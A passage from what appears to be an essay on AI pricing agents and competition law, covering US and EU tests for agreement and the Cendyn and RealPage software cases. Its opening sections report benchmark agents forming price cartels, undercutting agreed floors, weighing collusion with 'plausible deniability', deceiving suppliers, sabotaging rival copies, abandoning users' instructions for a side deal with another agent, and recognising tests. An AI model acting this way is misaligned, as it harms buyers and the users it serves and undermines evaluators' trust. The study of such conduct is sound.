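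Anthropic's experiment comes closest to the basic comparison, since it had versions with and without communication. Anthropic reports that the agents colluded in both, and that without a channel they matched each other's prices to the penny. Sellers with identical costs and products would also match to the penny under textbook competition, at a price of about 10, so the matching is evidence of collusion without messages only if the price was well above that. Anthropic gives neither the price levels nor the number of runs.

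Messages would probably matter most in markets with many sellers. In the markets Keppo and colleagues studied, where sellers could not send messages, high prices had almost disappeared once there were five sellers. If eight agents could hold a much higher price floor with a back-channel but not without one, the messages would have made possible what watching prices alone could not. Communication does not guarantee cooperation, though. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game with the same structure as the payoff table for A and B, Anthropic's agents could write to each other, but they all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time.

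### When an agent breaks the deal

The clearest breach of an agreement comes from the July round of Vending-Bench, in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026), the models were all paying $1.50 for a bottle of water when Sol proposed that none of them sell below $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. This reduced its margin from 65 cents to 64, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight.

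The $2.14 price is good evidence that the messages affected prices, because it is hard to explain except as one cent less than the agreed floor. A seller that breaks a price-fixing deal by a cent has still used the deal to decide what to charge. Customers also gained almost nothing from the breach at first.

According to Сизов, Opus emailed Sol the next day and accused it of manipulation. An agent that could not send messages could have responded to the low price but could not have made that accusation. The accusation shows that at least one agent here distinguished between being undercut and being misled. But Opus called Sol's move competitive rather than fraudulent and said it would not report Sol to head office. It then matched the $2.14 price, and Sol asked management to fine or disqualify Opus.

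Sol's complaint is weaker evidence that the agents took the deal seriously, since Sol had broken it first and stood to gain from a rival's punishment. Opus broke the deal too, by matching a price below the agreed floor. Human cartel members also cheat each other, and they have still made an agreement. But these breaches mean we can't assume that an agent went on to charge the price it promised in a transcript.

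Some complaints in the auctions are easy to mistake for accusations of breach. When Claude Sonnet 4 objected that "S1's aggressive pricing" was hurting all sellers and proposed a minimum ask of 80, it was complaining about a low price and did not refer to any promise S1 had made.

Another of Anthropic's experiments, which did not involve prices, provides better evidence of agents keeping a deal. Three copies of a model each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. They soon began sabotaging each other's work. In several runs with Claude Mythos 5, the agents agreed to a performance contest, and the losers handed the program to the winner and gave up on what their own users had asked for. An agent can therefore stick to an arrangement with another agent even when it conflicts with its instructions. The experiment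 does not show whether an agent would do so for long in a market, where every sale rewards undercutting.

### Do newer models still do this?

Some agents join price cartels, but the pattern varies considerably from one release to the next. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published in May, found that Claude Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, though less than earlier Claude models had. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) followed in June, and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), also from Andon Labs, in September. The table shows the arena results since June.

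| Round | Models | Arena games | Price collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 5 | Only Fable 5 proposed it; Opus 4.8 accepted; GPT-5.5 never did |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | 6 | Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in every game |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | 4 | None |

In one run, Fable 5's private reasoning correctly described price fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap at least that wide would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally inclined to collude. Fable 5 also sent about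 six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to propose coordination. Andon Labs found that email volume did not fully explain the difference, because the share of Fable 5's emails that concerned coordination was also more than double that of Opus 4.8.

The September result is the most encouraging. Opus 5.5 evidently noticed the opportunity to collude, since it considered doing so about thirty times and rejected it every time. But there were only four games, and neither of its opponents colluded. In June, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude but never issued any. A model with the same habit would show no sign of it in a market where nobody made the first offer. All three models in the September round also deceived their suppliers, even though none of them colluded on prices.

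Models may also behave differently because they know they are being tested. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, relays Andon Labs' finding that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the single-player benchmark and remembered details from the paper describing it. The model suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were part of the test. Such suspicion could make a model either more or less careful than it would be in a real business. Andon Labs thinks that Fable 5 often excused its misconduct because it knew that no real customers were involved.

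### Imitating the language of business

A sceptic can accept all these transcripts and still deny that the agents agreed to anything. Language models learn from human writing, which includes plenty of business correspondence and stories about cartels. A model given a rival, a profit target and a chat window may simply write what people in that position tend to write. The auction instructions encouraged this by supplying trading jargon and the name of an invented exchange. On this view, Gemini 2.5 Pro was imitating what a trader might write in that situation when it wrote "We must stay firm and not undercut".

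Anthropic's research gives the objection some support, because copies of a model often produce the same output without influencing each other. When 30 agents began work on a computer game, 18 gave their code branch the same name. If the agents in a market are copies of one model, a proposal and a matching reply could likewise come from a shared tendency rather than from one agent persuading the other.

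But imitation cannot be the whole explanation. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 come from the same company and presumably learned from much the same human writing, yet one took part in cartels in every arena game and the other in none. Something in their later training must have caused the difference. The talk also served a purpose when Sol proposed a floor of $2.15 and then charged $2.14.

Another reply is that courts judge human parties by their outward words and conduct. A judge cannot observe what a sales manager privately meant by an email, so she looks at its wording, the rival's answer and the prices both firms then charged. If the manager had copied the wording from a film about a cartel and then charged the agreed price, the copying would be no defence. If two agents produce the same record, it seems arbitrary to ignore it because of where they learned the phrases.

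This reply works well for establishing what the agents communicated to each other, but less well for establishing a meeting of minds. Courts treat a person's words as evidence of what that person intended, and it is disputed whether an agent's words express any intention. The form of an exchange also cannot show that it was unlawful. The auction agents who settled a price with a single buyer also made offers and received acceptances, as agents for buyers and sellers do in ordinary bargaining.

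## How competition law separates agreement from parallel conduct

Firms that fix prices rarely sign a written agreement. A court usually knows only that several rivals raised their prices at about the same time, and it must decide whether they agreed to do so or merely watched and followed each other. American and European courts use different tests, both developed with human sellers in mind.

### The American test

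An American court first checks whether the firms acted in parallel. It then looks for plus factors, and if these are strong enough, it may infer that the firms committed themselves to a common scheme. The Supreme Court developed this test over almost seventy years.

In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, asking them to make cheaper cinemas charge a minimum ticket price for second runs of their films. Every letter named all eight addressees. The distributors largely complied, and the Court upheld a finding that they had agreed with each other, without proof that they had ever discussed it. Each knew that the plan called for joint action and went along with it. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *If It Takes Two to Tango, Do They Conspire?* (2007), the language of this decision and of *American Tobacco* (1946) implied that parallel conduct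 alone could sometimes prove a conspiracy.

In *Theatre Enterprises* (1954), a cinema in suburban Baltimore sued distributors that had all refused to supply it with first-run films. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a jury may treat matching behaviour as evidence of an agreement, but that the behaviour does not conclusively prove one and is not in itself an offence. The test is whether the conduct came from "independent decision or from an agreement, tacit or express", wording the Court repeated in *Bell Atlantic Corporation v. Twombly* (2007).

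In *Monsanto* (1984), a herbicide maker had dropped a distributor that sold at a discount, after other distributors complained. To prove an agreement, the Court required evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the companies acted independently. It described an agreement as a conscious commitment to a common scheme. Two years later, in *Matsushita*, the Court applied a similar standard to summary judgment, the stage at which a judge can end a case without a trial.

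In *Brooke Group* (1993), a case about predatory pricing of cigarettes, the Court said that conscious parallelism is "not in itself unlawful." It also doubted that conscious parallelism works very well, since price signals are "a blunt and imprecise means of ensuring smooth cooperation." That doubt offers less reassurance about learning agents, which in the 2020 pricing experiment responded to a rival's price cut in the next period.

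*Twombly* moved the test to the start of the lawsuit. Telephone customers alleged that the regional phone companies had agreed to stay out of each other's territories. They pointed out that the companies had stayed out, and that a chief executive had said moving in might earn "a quick dollar" but wouldn't be right. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain facts "plausibly suggesting (not merely consistent with) agreement", and that this one did not. Its main practical reason was that a company may pay to settle even a weak claim to avoid the cost of discovery, the stage before trial in which each side must hand over documents.

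### Why motive and self-sacrifice prove little

The Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), a federal appeals decision about hotel pricing software, gives a non-exhaustive list of three common types of plus factor: a motive to fix prices, acts against the firm's own interest, and evidence of a traditional conspiracy. An act is against a firm's interest if it would be irrational in a competitive market.

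A and B have a motive to coordinate, but so do any two sellers in their position, including sellers who have never coordinated. A also seems to act against its own interest when it passes up the quick gain from undercutting B, but the threat of retaliation can make keeping its price up the more profitable choice. Finding both plus factors therefore tells a court only that A and B sell in a market where coordination is profitable. The Third Circuit accepts that in an oligopoly, a market with a few dominant sellers, evidence of motive and of action against self-interest may do little more than describe the market.

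Giving a rival confidential price information is more revealing than some other sacrifices, because it weakens a firm's position unless the firm expects something in return. Watching the market does not explain why a firm would do this. The Third Circuit cites an earlier decision that treats such disclosures as possible evidence of something beyond interdependence.

In a concentrated market, a plaintiff's case depends largely on evidence of a traditional conspiracy, such as proof that the firms "exchanged assurances of common action or otherwise adopted a common plan." The plaintiff has to show something that interdependence alone would not produce, but does not need a record of a meeting or conversation.

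The Seventh Circuit's *In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation* (2015) shows how hard it is to separate agreement from parallel conduct. Between 2005 and late 2008, four American phone companies raised the price of a single text message to 20 cents, from as low as 2 cents, while their costs were falling. They belonged to the same trade association, and according to the complaint they had suddenly replaced varied and complicated price structures with a uniform one before raising prices by a third. In 2010 the court found this suspicious enough for the suit to continue, but after three years of discovery the customers lost without a trial.

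The plaintiffs' main exhibit was an email in which a T-Mobile executive called the company's latest price increase "colusive [sic] and opportunistic." Richard Posner, who wrote the court's opinion, thought the executive meant tacit collusion. In an earlier email, the executive had written that the other companies were raising prices "but that doesn't mean we have to follow", which he would be unlikely to have written if T-Mobile had promised to follow. On this reasoning, an agent's private notes about a "stable cooperative equilibrium" would not prove an agreement unless something else showed it had communicated with its rival.

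Economic evidence did not help much. Posner lists several signs of a cartel, such as market shares that never change or a burst of competition on everything except price, but all of them are also consistent with tacit collusion. A court that finds these signs still can't tell which explanation is right, though their absence makes both less likely.

One piece of evidence did involve communication. An AT&T executive had told the trade association's president that the members "all try not to surprise each other" and tend to warn the group before doing anything major. The court gave this little weight because the price increases came well after the meetings and nobody had shown what information the members exchanged.

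### The European test

A European court might have taken more interest in that remark, because Article 101 covers concerted practices as well as agreements.

European courts look for a *concurrence of wills* when deciding whether companies have made an agreement. The leading case is *Bayer* (2000, upheld on appeal in 2004). Bayer had cut its supplies of a heart drug to French and Spanish wholesalers to stop them from reselling it in Britain, where it cost more. The European Commission argued that the wholesalers had accepted an export ban by continuing to buy from Bayer. The courts disagreed, because the wholesalers had kept trying to get round the policy, and continuing to deal with a company does not by itself turn that company's policy into an agreement.

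According to a judgment summary in the case-law database Lexploria, firms make an agreement by expressing a joint intention to act in a certain way on the market, whether or not they consider themselves bound "in law, in fact or morally".

The definition of a concerted practice comes from *Suiker Unie* (1975), a case about sugar producers. Firms may watch their competitors and "adapt themselves intelligently" to what those competitors do or are likely to do. They must not have direct or indirect contact that influences a competitor's conduct or reveals their own plans, if the purpose or effect is to create abnormal conditions of competition. Telling a rival what you intend to charge is therefore generally unlawful.

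In *A. Ahlström Osakeyhtiö and others v Commission of the European Communities* (1993), usually known as *Wood Pulp*, the European Court of Justice held that parallel conduct proves concertation only if there is no other plausible explanation. The Commission had found that 40 wood pulp producers and three of their trade associations had concerted on prices, based partly on the producers' price announcements to customers. The Court held that these announcements were not in themselves a concerted practice, because a producer making one still could not be sure what the others would do.

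Where firms have been in contact, the test is much stricter. *Anic* (1999) treated agreements and concerted practices as the same kind of collusion, differing in intensity and form. A concerted practice requires that firms concert with each other, that conduct on the market follows, and that the concertation causes the conduct. But the Court presumes the causal link by assuming, unless the firms prove otherwise, that those who stay in the market take account of what they have learned from each other.

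In *T-Mobile v NMa* (2009), the European Court of Justice held that this presumption can apply even after a single meeting. Representatives of the five Dutch mobile operators had met on 13 June 2001 and discussed cutting the commission they paid dealers, and confidential information had come up. The Court also held that an exchange has an anticompetitive object if it can remove uncertainty about the timing, extent and details of a change in conduct, even if the exchange has no direct connection with consumer prices.

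According to the same judgment, the parties' intention "is not an essential factor" in deciding whether a concerted practice restricts competition. But for a concerted practice to exist, firms must *knowingly* substitute cooperation for competition.

### A message in a booking system

The facts of *Eturas* (2016) are the closest to those of A and B, since the rivals did not need to meet and software did part of the work. Lithuanian travel agencies sold holidays through a shared online booking system run by the company Eturas. According to the judgment, which EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas* reproduces in full, its director emailed at least one agency in August 2009, asking it to vote on cutting the online discount from 4% to between 1% and 3%. Two days later, at 12.20 pm, the system's administrator sent at least two agencies a message announcing that, from 2 pm, the system would automatically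 reduce any discount above 3%, which would help to "normalise the conditions of competition." Agencies could still give larger discounts, but they had to take extra technical steps to do so.

Lithuania's competition authority found that 30 agencies had taken part in a concerted practice. The agencies had not replied to the message, and some denied receiving or reading it.

The Court treated the agencies' knowledge of the message separately from their response to it. Because of the presumption of innocence, sending a message does not alone prove that the recipient ought to have known what was in it. A national court may presume that an agency knew if other objective and consistent evidence supports this, but the agency must have a realistic chance to show that it never received the message or did not look at it until later.

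An agency that knew of the message can count as having tacitly assented. It could avoid liability by publicly distancing itself from the plan, reporting it to the authorities, or producing other evidence, such as a record of consistently giving discounts above 3%. A clear objection to the administrator could also be enough, since an agency could not know which competitors had received the message. An agency that did not know of the message would not be liable merely because the system had capped its discounts.

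In both *Eturas* and *Interstate Circuit*, an outsider proposed a common course of action to competitors, who went along with it without having to speak to each other. Their knowledge of the proposal largely took the place of a spoken promise.

### Why the law tolerates tacit collusion

Tacit and express collusion can harm buyers equally, so the legal distinction needs a justification. Donald Turner, a Harvard law professor and economist, gave the classic one in 1962. He concluded that "mere interdependence of basic price decisions is not conspiracy", a line the U.S. Supreme Court quotes in *Twombly*. He argued that a seller with few rivals has to consider how they will react, just as any rational seller considers the conditions it faces. If a court ordered the seller to ignore its rivals when setting its price, the seller would not know how to comply.

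Posner disagreed in 1969. He argued that a seller who raises its price expecting others to follow is making something like an offer, which the others accept by following. The payoff table makes the comparison look reasonable. If A moves to the high price first, its profit drops from 4 to 1 until B joins it, and B gives up 9 to earn 6. Each makes a sacrifice that pays off only if the other cooperates. Posner reasoned that because sellers choose to do this, the law could deter them with penalties, as it deters members of a cartel.

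By the time of *Text Messaging*, Posner had changed his mind. He wrote for the Seventh Circuit that tacit collusion is not illegal "and probably shouldn't be." He was disagreeing with Louis Kaplow, another Harvard law professor, whose book *Competition Policy and Price Fixing* (2013) argues that the Sherman Act should cover it. Panner (2018), who represented Verizon in the case, points out that Kaplow had praised the 1969 article.

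Kaplow objects that the line between tacit and express collusion has no sound economic basis. The harm comes from the high price, but liability depends on a particular kind of communication. This may even direct enforcement at the wrong markets. Two sellers who can see each other's prices may not need to talk to collude, whereas ten sellers probably do. A rule against talking therefore tends to catch groups that find it hard to collude and miss those that find it easy. The experiments with pricing agents strengthen this objection, because pairs of agents often kept prices well above the competitive level without any way to communicate.

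Posner's reply is mostly about what a court could order. If the price that maximises joint profits is illegal, a seller needs to know which price is legal. Requiring it to charge its costs plus a reasonable return would turn antitrust law into price regulation of the kind once common for public utilities. A firm that entered the market and charged the going rate would also be a tacit colluder, so the rule might discourage entry that could bring prices down. Posner adds that each seller may leave its rivals' loyal customers alone for fear of retaliation, and a ban on tacit collusion could oblige it to pursue them.

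It is also hard to know why sellers follow a competitor's price rise. If one seller raises its price and three follow, the three may fear a price war or think the leader knows something about demand that they don't. Sethi calls this uncertainty the problem of proof, and the lack of a workable order the problem of remedy.

Kaplow is right that the harm is the same, but a judge would still have to decide what to order in an injunction. In the payoff table, the competitive price is the low one. In a real market, a court would have to estimate that price from costs and demand, and revise the estimate whenever either changed. This objection may be weaker when software sets prices, since a court could order a firm to change its program without setting the price itself. Some reform proposals are based on this approach.

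### The verdict on cases 1 and 2

The table sets out what each step of the two tests needs and how the test cases fare.

| Step | What it depends on | Case 1 (silent) | Case 2 (message) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: parallel conduct | Outward conduct | Yes | Yes |
| US: motive and acts against self-interest | Conduct and market conditions | Present, but weak evidence | Present, but weak evidence |
| US: exchange of assurances | Words or conduct | No | Yes, between the agents |
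| US: conscious commitment to a common scheme | A state of mind, which courts infer from the evidence | Nothing to infer it from | No ruling |
| EU: direct or indirect contact | Outward conduct | No | Yes, between the agents |
| EU: awareness and knowing cooperation | A state of mind | No contact to be aware of | No ruling |
| EU: later conduct that the contact caused | Outward conduct, with the cause presumed | No contact to cause it | Yes, if the contact counts |

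Case 1 is lawful under both tests as they stand. In the US, the high prices are conscious parallelism at most. In Europe, A and B have adapted to each other without contact. But no court has yet ruled on agents that learned to coordinate by themselves, and Sethi calls the arguments that the Sherman Act can't apply to them "only anticipatory".

Better economic evidence would not change this verdict. If an expert tested the two agents and found that each reliably punishes the other's price cuts, an economist would call that good evidence of collusion. But a court would treat the same finding as an explanation of the high prices that involves no agreement, and in Europe such an explanation is enough to defeat an inference of agreement from parallel conduct alone.

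Case 2, unlike case 1, includes communication. According to the Seventh Circuit, a firm may raise its price while counting on its competitors to do the same, "but without any communication with them on the subject". If people had written the messages, a court would have direct evidence of price fixing and would not need plus factors. The Third Circuit repeats an old rule that "prices are fixed when they are agreed upon", so breaking the agreement, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with its one-cent cut, would be no defence for a human seller.

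Case 2 is difficult because nobody at A or B wrote or read the messages. The American test requires a *conscious* commitment, which courts infer from words and conduct. They have not needed to decide whether it means anything more than those outward signs, because human parties who show the signs normally have the state of mind too. If a judge goes by outward signs and treats the messages as the firms' own, this is ordinary price fixing. If the judge requires an actual state of mind, the claim fails unless the agents can have one that counts or somebody at each firm has one. No American court has ruled on a price agreement that only software negotiated.

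Buyers might never get as far as that argument. They can see the two matching prices but not the messages, which are on the sellers' computers. Under *Twombly*, a complaint that describes only the prices fails before discovery, so the buyers would need other facts suggesting an agreement before they could ask for the messages. Without a leak or a government investigation, case 2 looks the same to them as case 1.

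The European test is easier to meet for outward conduct. The agents were in direct contact and removed each other's uncertainty about future prices, and under *T-Mobile* a single exchange can be enough. Even if B's agent had received the proposal and raised its price without replying, a court could treat that as tacit assent under the reasoning in *Eturas*, provided B was aware of the message.

That condition is hard to apply when an agent handles a firm's messages. A travel agency could defend itself by proving that it had not looked at the message. B's staff never looked at the message they received, but B's agent read and answered it. No European court has decided whether an agent's reading counts as the firm's awareness. If it does, any firm that lets software handle its correspondence loses the defence. If it doesn't, a firm can protect itself by never checking what its agent writes.

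Suppose a manager at B later opens the log, finds the exchange and leaves the price unchanged. B is then in much the same position as a travel agency that had read the administrator's message. A court could presume that B took part from then on unless it objected, reported the matter or began to undercut A consistently. *Interstate Circuit* would support a similar inference in the US, at least if somebody at A also knew of the exchange.

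## When rival firms use the same pricing software

In the shared-service case, firms A and B deal only with the pricing service, so buyers who sue have to show that the firms also agreed with each other.

American lawyers call this arrangement a *hub-and-spoke conspiracy*. The service is the hub, the subscribers are the spokes, and an agreement between the subscribers is the *rim*. In *Interstate Circuit*, the cinema chain was the hub and the film distributors were the spokes, and the letters naming every addressee helped to establish the rim. If there is a rim, the arrangement is price fixing and illegal per se. Otherwise, it is only a number of separate contracts with a common supplier, which most industries have.

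Two federal appeals courts have ruled on guests' lawsuits against casino-hotels that took price recommendations from the same software company, Cendyn. One court let the case before it continue and the other did not.

### The Atlantic City allegations

In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars*, guests are suing Cendyn and a group of Atlantic City casino-hotels over room prices since June 2018. A trial judge dismissed the suit, and the Third Circuit revived it on 29 July 2026. At this stage a court must treat the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so the allegations described below have not yet been tested against evidence.

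According to the guests, Cendyn's Rainmaker software connects to each hotel's computer system and continuously collects unpublished data on its current room prices and occupancy. The software analyses this data together with the same kind of data from competing hotels. Several times a day, it calculates an "optimal" rate for each hotel and loads it into that hotel's system. Only hotel staff with special permission can change the rate. Cendyn allegedly reserves overrides for times of "need and extreme circumstances" and scores each hotel on how often it uses them. The guests say that hotels charge the recommended rate 90% of the time, but that figure comes from Cendyn's statements about its clients and may not be accurate for each hotel in the case.

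Between 2017 and 2019, the hotels' combined occupancy fell by 8% while their room revenue rose by about 22%. In 2022 they rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them, though general inflation of roughly 14% accounts for part of that increase. At Hard Rock, which opened in 2018, however, prices showed no clear trend and occupancy mostly rose. Its new rooms may have drawn guests away from the other hotels, which would help explain their falling occupancy but not their rising rates.

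A hotel acting alone may also prefer to rent fewer rooms for more money. The Third Circuit thought this less likely for a casino-hotel, because people who rent a room also gamble. Gambling brought in about 55% of the Atlantic City industry's revenue in 2019, and rooms only 19%. Suppose a hotel can fill 800 rooms a night at $130 or 900 rooms at $100. An ordinary hotel would charge the higher rate, which brings in $104,000 instead of $90,000. But if each occupied room also brings in $200 from gambling, the hotel makes more at the lower rate, $270,000 compared with $264,000.

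### Why the court inferred an agreement

The trial judge had dismissed the suit mainly because the hotels had signed up for the software at different times over 14 years, the guests had not adequately alleged that the software pooled the hotels' data, and each hotel kept the final say over its prices.

The Third Circuit rejected all three of the hotels' arguments. The relevant parallel conduct was the hotels' continued use of the software and the movement of their prices after 2017, regardless of when each had signed up. The software could also have become capable of coordinating prices after some of the hotels had adopted it. The court found that the guests had alleged the pooling and could not be expected to explain how proprietary software works before discovery. The hotels' power to override the software did not help them, because departing from an agreed price is not a defence. However,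 the court added that the claim might well have failed if the hotels had routinely charged prices other than the software's.

The inference depends largely on what the hotels knew. The guests allege that each hotel understood that its recommended rates drew on the others' confidential data, and knew that the others understood this too. They also allege that a Cendyn executive publicly encouraged hotels to "avoid the infamous 'race to the bottom'", and that Cendyn led discussions with industry managers, including some from these hotels, about avoiding price wars. If this is true, each hotel had good reason to think that its competitors were following the same plan and would not undercut it. The distributors in *Interstate Circuit* were in much the same position once they had read the letter.

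The court overstated its case when it said of the high room rates that "we can think of no other explanation" than collusion. In the same opinion, it accepts that fear of retaliation can keep prices up in an oligopoly. Pooling confidential data is better evidence of collusion, because that fear doesn't explain it. But pooling also has an innocent explanation, since more data can improve demand forecasts, and better forecasts don't always help sellers collude. In a footnote, the Third Circuit cites a 2019 paper by Miklós-Thal and Tucker, who found that better forecasts make undercutting more tempting when customers are likely to pay high prices.

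The judges made no "assumptions or conclusions about how Cendyn's dynamic pricing software works". The suit has gone back to the trial court, where the guests will need evidence. If discovery shows that Rainmaker prices each hotel's rooms using only that hotel's own data and public information, the guests will lose the strongest part of their case. Neither side appears to have asked for a rehearing or Supreme Court review since July.

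### The Las Vegas case

The Ninth Circuit had upheld the dismissal of a similar suit, about hotels on the Las Vegas Strip, in August 2025. Judge Carlos Bea wrote the opinion in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*.

The Las Vegas guests originally claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use Cendyn's software and follow its recommendations. On appeal, they dropped that claim and argued only that the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn, taken together, had raised prices. The Ninth Circuit therefore assumed, without deciding, that the hotels had not agreed with each other, and asked whether the licences were unlawful anyway.

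Judge Bea concluded that the hotels' licences did not restrain trade, because each one required the hotel to pay Cendyn and Cendyn to supply the software, but left the hotel free to set its own prices. He also declined to call the licences vertical agreements in the market for hotel rooms because, in his view, pricing advice, like tax advice, is not an ingredient of a hotel room.

He also gave the example of a research firm that studies what visitors to the Strip want. Several hotels buy its findings, learn that guests like to sleep late, and start charging extra for a late check-out. The hotels have used the same information and raised some prices, but each has as much reason to compete as before. Bea applied the same reasoning to the software, concluding that the hotels' separate decisions to use it were only parallel conduct, even if each knew that its competitors used it.

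The opinion leaves considerable room for other cases to come out differently. Bea wrote that hotels would "undoubtedly" break the law if they agreed among themselves to follow a third party's price recommendations, even if they were free to reject them. He wrote that his analysis "might change" if Cendyn had shared each hotel's confidential information with the others. He also left open whether a firm restrains trade when it independently gives an outside company binding control over its prices.

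### Do the rulings conflict?

The two appeals differed less in what the guests said about the software than the results suggest.

| | Las Vegas | Atlantic City |
|---|---|---|
| Claim on appeal | Separate licences raised prices | The hotels agreed with each other |
| Hotels gave Cendyn confidential data | Alleged | Alleged |
| Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to price another's rooms | Not alleged | Alleged |
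| Recommendations accepted 90% of the time | Alleged | Alleged |
| Overrides required permission | Alleged | Alleged, with scores for how often hotels overrode |
| Result | Dismissal upheld | Suit revived |

Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that the rulings can largely be reconciled because the cases differed in the claims brought, the alleged pooling of data and the hotels' adherence to the recommended prices. The difference in adherence is weak, since both groups of guests cited the 90% figure and the need for permission to override, but the other two differences are enough to explain the results. Another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026), sees an emerging consensus that a claim of agreement can survive dismissal only if competitors allegedly contributed confidential data to a common pool.

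*Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that the Atlantic City ruling will lead to Supreme Court review. On 20 April 2026, three months before the Third Circuit ruled, the Court declined to hear the Las Vegas case. By declining, it took no position on whether the Ninth Circuit was right.

The two rulings do not strictly conflict, since a lower court could follow both, but the judges differed in how suspiciously they viewed similar behaviour. The Las Vegas guests also complained that their hotels had stopped trying to fill rooms and started charging higher rates, and Bea answered that firms are supposed to maximise profit. The Third Circuit treated much the same change in Atlantic City as a sign of collusion. Bea was assuming there was no agreement, which explains some of the difference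 but probably not all of it.

Much also depends on how generously a judge reads a complaint. The trial judge in New Jersey thought the Atlantic City complaint was substantially similar to the Las Vegas one and found no adequate allegation of pooling in it, but the Third Circuit found several. Other trial courts have also divided. Arnold & Porter report that a court in Washington State allowed a per se claim to proceed in 2024 against Yardi, which makes rental software, while a court in Illinois dismissed a case against the travel-technology company Amadeus in March 2026.

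The best-known dispute, over RealPage's rental software, led to a settlement that also focuses on data. Under the terms the US Department of Justice proposed in November 2025, RealPage may not use competing landlords' non-public data to calculate rents, and may train its models on such data only if it is at least 12 months old. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limited rent decreases, stop collecting sensitive information through market surveys, and accept a court-appointed monitor. Competing landlords can still use the same software. A settlement sets no precedent, but these terms indicate what the government considered dangerous about the product.

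### Who agreed in case 3

Whether A and B have an agreement in case 3 depends on facts that the original description left out. A court that followed the Third Circuit would let a price-fixing claim go ahead if A knew that B subscribed, each firm knew that the service used the other's private data to recommend its price, and both nearly always charged the recommended price. If A thought it was buying a forecasting tool and did not know that B used it, it is hard to see what common scheme A could have committed itself to. Under European law, the outcome would probably also depend on what the firms knew, as it did in *Eturas*, where the travel agencies' shared booking system capped their discounts.

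The agreement in question is between the firms, because one program prices for both and has no second program to agree with. In the payoff table, if A and B choose their prices separately, A's confidence that B will charge the high price makes undercutting look safer, because A can earn 9 instead of 6. The shared service solves this problem only if A and B stop choosing separately, which is their contribution to the agreement. A program that sets both prices and aims for the highest joint profit can compare the four possible totals (8, 10, 10 and 12) and pick the high price for each firm. Those prices last as long as neither firm takes back its pricing decision, which is why the limits on overriding matter so much in the Atlantic City case.

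The program's intelligence makes no difference. The Third Circuit quotes a test proposed in 2017 by Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. She asked whether "a guy named Bob" may collect confidential pricing plans from every firm in a market and then tell them all what to charge. She thought that if Bob may not do this, an algorithm probably may not either. On this approach, the software is an intermediary for firms that know what they are taking part in. The ruling therefore gives little help with case 2, in which two programs make a deal without anyone at either firm knowing.

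### Spreadsheets and general-purpose models

The Atlantic City hotels argued that there is no problem with several businesses separately choosing the same service, according to Law360's *Karen Cornish-Adebiyi, et al v. Caesars Entertainment Inc, et al*. The International Center for Law & Economics, which filed a brief supporting them, asked where liability would end. It imagined petrol stations using the same pricing formula in Excel, retailers buying the same market surveys, and manufacturers planning production with the same forecasting software.

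The Third Circuit called the warning "well taken" but said the examples oversimplified the case. In the examples, each business uses its tool separately. The Atlantic City hotels allegedly sent confidential data to a hub that combined it and returned prices based on it, and each hotel could be confident that the others would not undercut those prices. Rainmaker also allegedly coordinated prices for most of the market.

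This answer works for an ordinary spreadsheet, but less well if every petrol station in town knows that the others use a formula that matches the highest price nearby. Each station can then be fairly confident that the others won't undercut it, even though nobody has shared any data. The court said that its case involved more than firms using identical formulas "without colluding on the prices", but a judge would still have to decide whether the stations had colluded.

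Shared pricing software is a practical problem with AI agents because many firms build their agents on the same few general-purpose models. Suppose rival firms A and B license the same model from its developer. Each firm's agent sees only that firm's data and public prices, and the developer passes nothing between them. The agents may still arrive at similar high prices, as copies of one model did in several of the pricing experiments.

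Neither appeals court considered a case like this, but A and B would very probably win under both rulings. The Ninth Circuit would treat two licences with the same supplier as parallel conduct, even if each firm knew about the other's. The Third Circuit's reasons for distinguishing spreadsheets would also favour A and B, since their agents run separately and share no confidential information. The developer supplies both firms but doesn't collect their data to coordinate their prices, so it is not a hub in the relevant sense.

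The result changes if A and B discuss the choice. If they agree to use the same model with the same instructions because they have noticed that it avoids price wars, they have made an ordinary horizontal agreement, even though neither knows what price the model will set.

The outcome is less clear if a consultant sells both firms the same instructions, tells each that its competitors are using them, and advertises them as a way to keep prices up. On Holland & Knight's account of the consensus, a court would dismiss the claim because the firms haven't pooled any data. But the Supreme Court found a conspiracy in *Interstate Circuit* even though the distributors hadn't pooled data. Firms can adopt a common plan without pooling data, though pooled data is good evidence that they have adopted one.

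The developer could also train later versions of the model on its customers' conversations. B's agent might then draw on what A's agent had written about A's costs and planned prices, which would bring the firms' situation closer to that of the Atlantic City hotels. The RealPage settlement sets an age limit on training data because of this kind of risk. To infer an agreement, a court would still need evidence that A and B knew about the training and expected each other to go along with the resulting prices.

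## How contract law treats deals made by software

Competition courts have not yet ruled on a pact like the one in the message case, but courts applying contract law have long dealt with deals that no human reviewed, and they usually enforce them. Someone who orders a book from an online shop has a contract with the shop, even if all its staff are asleep at the time.

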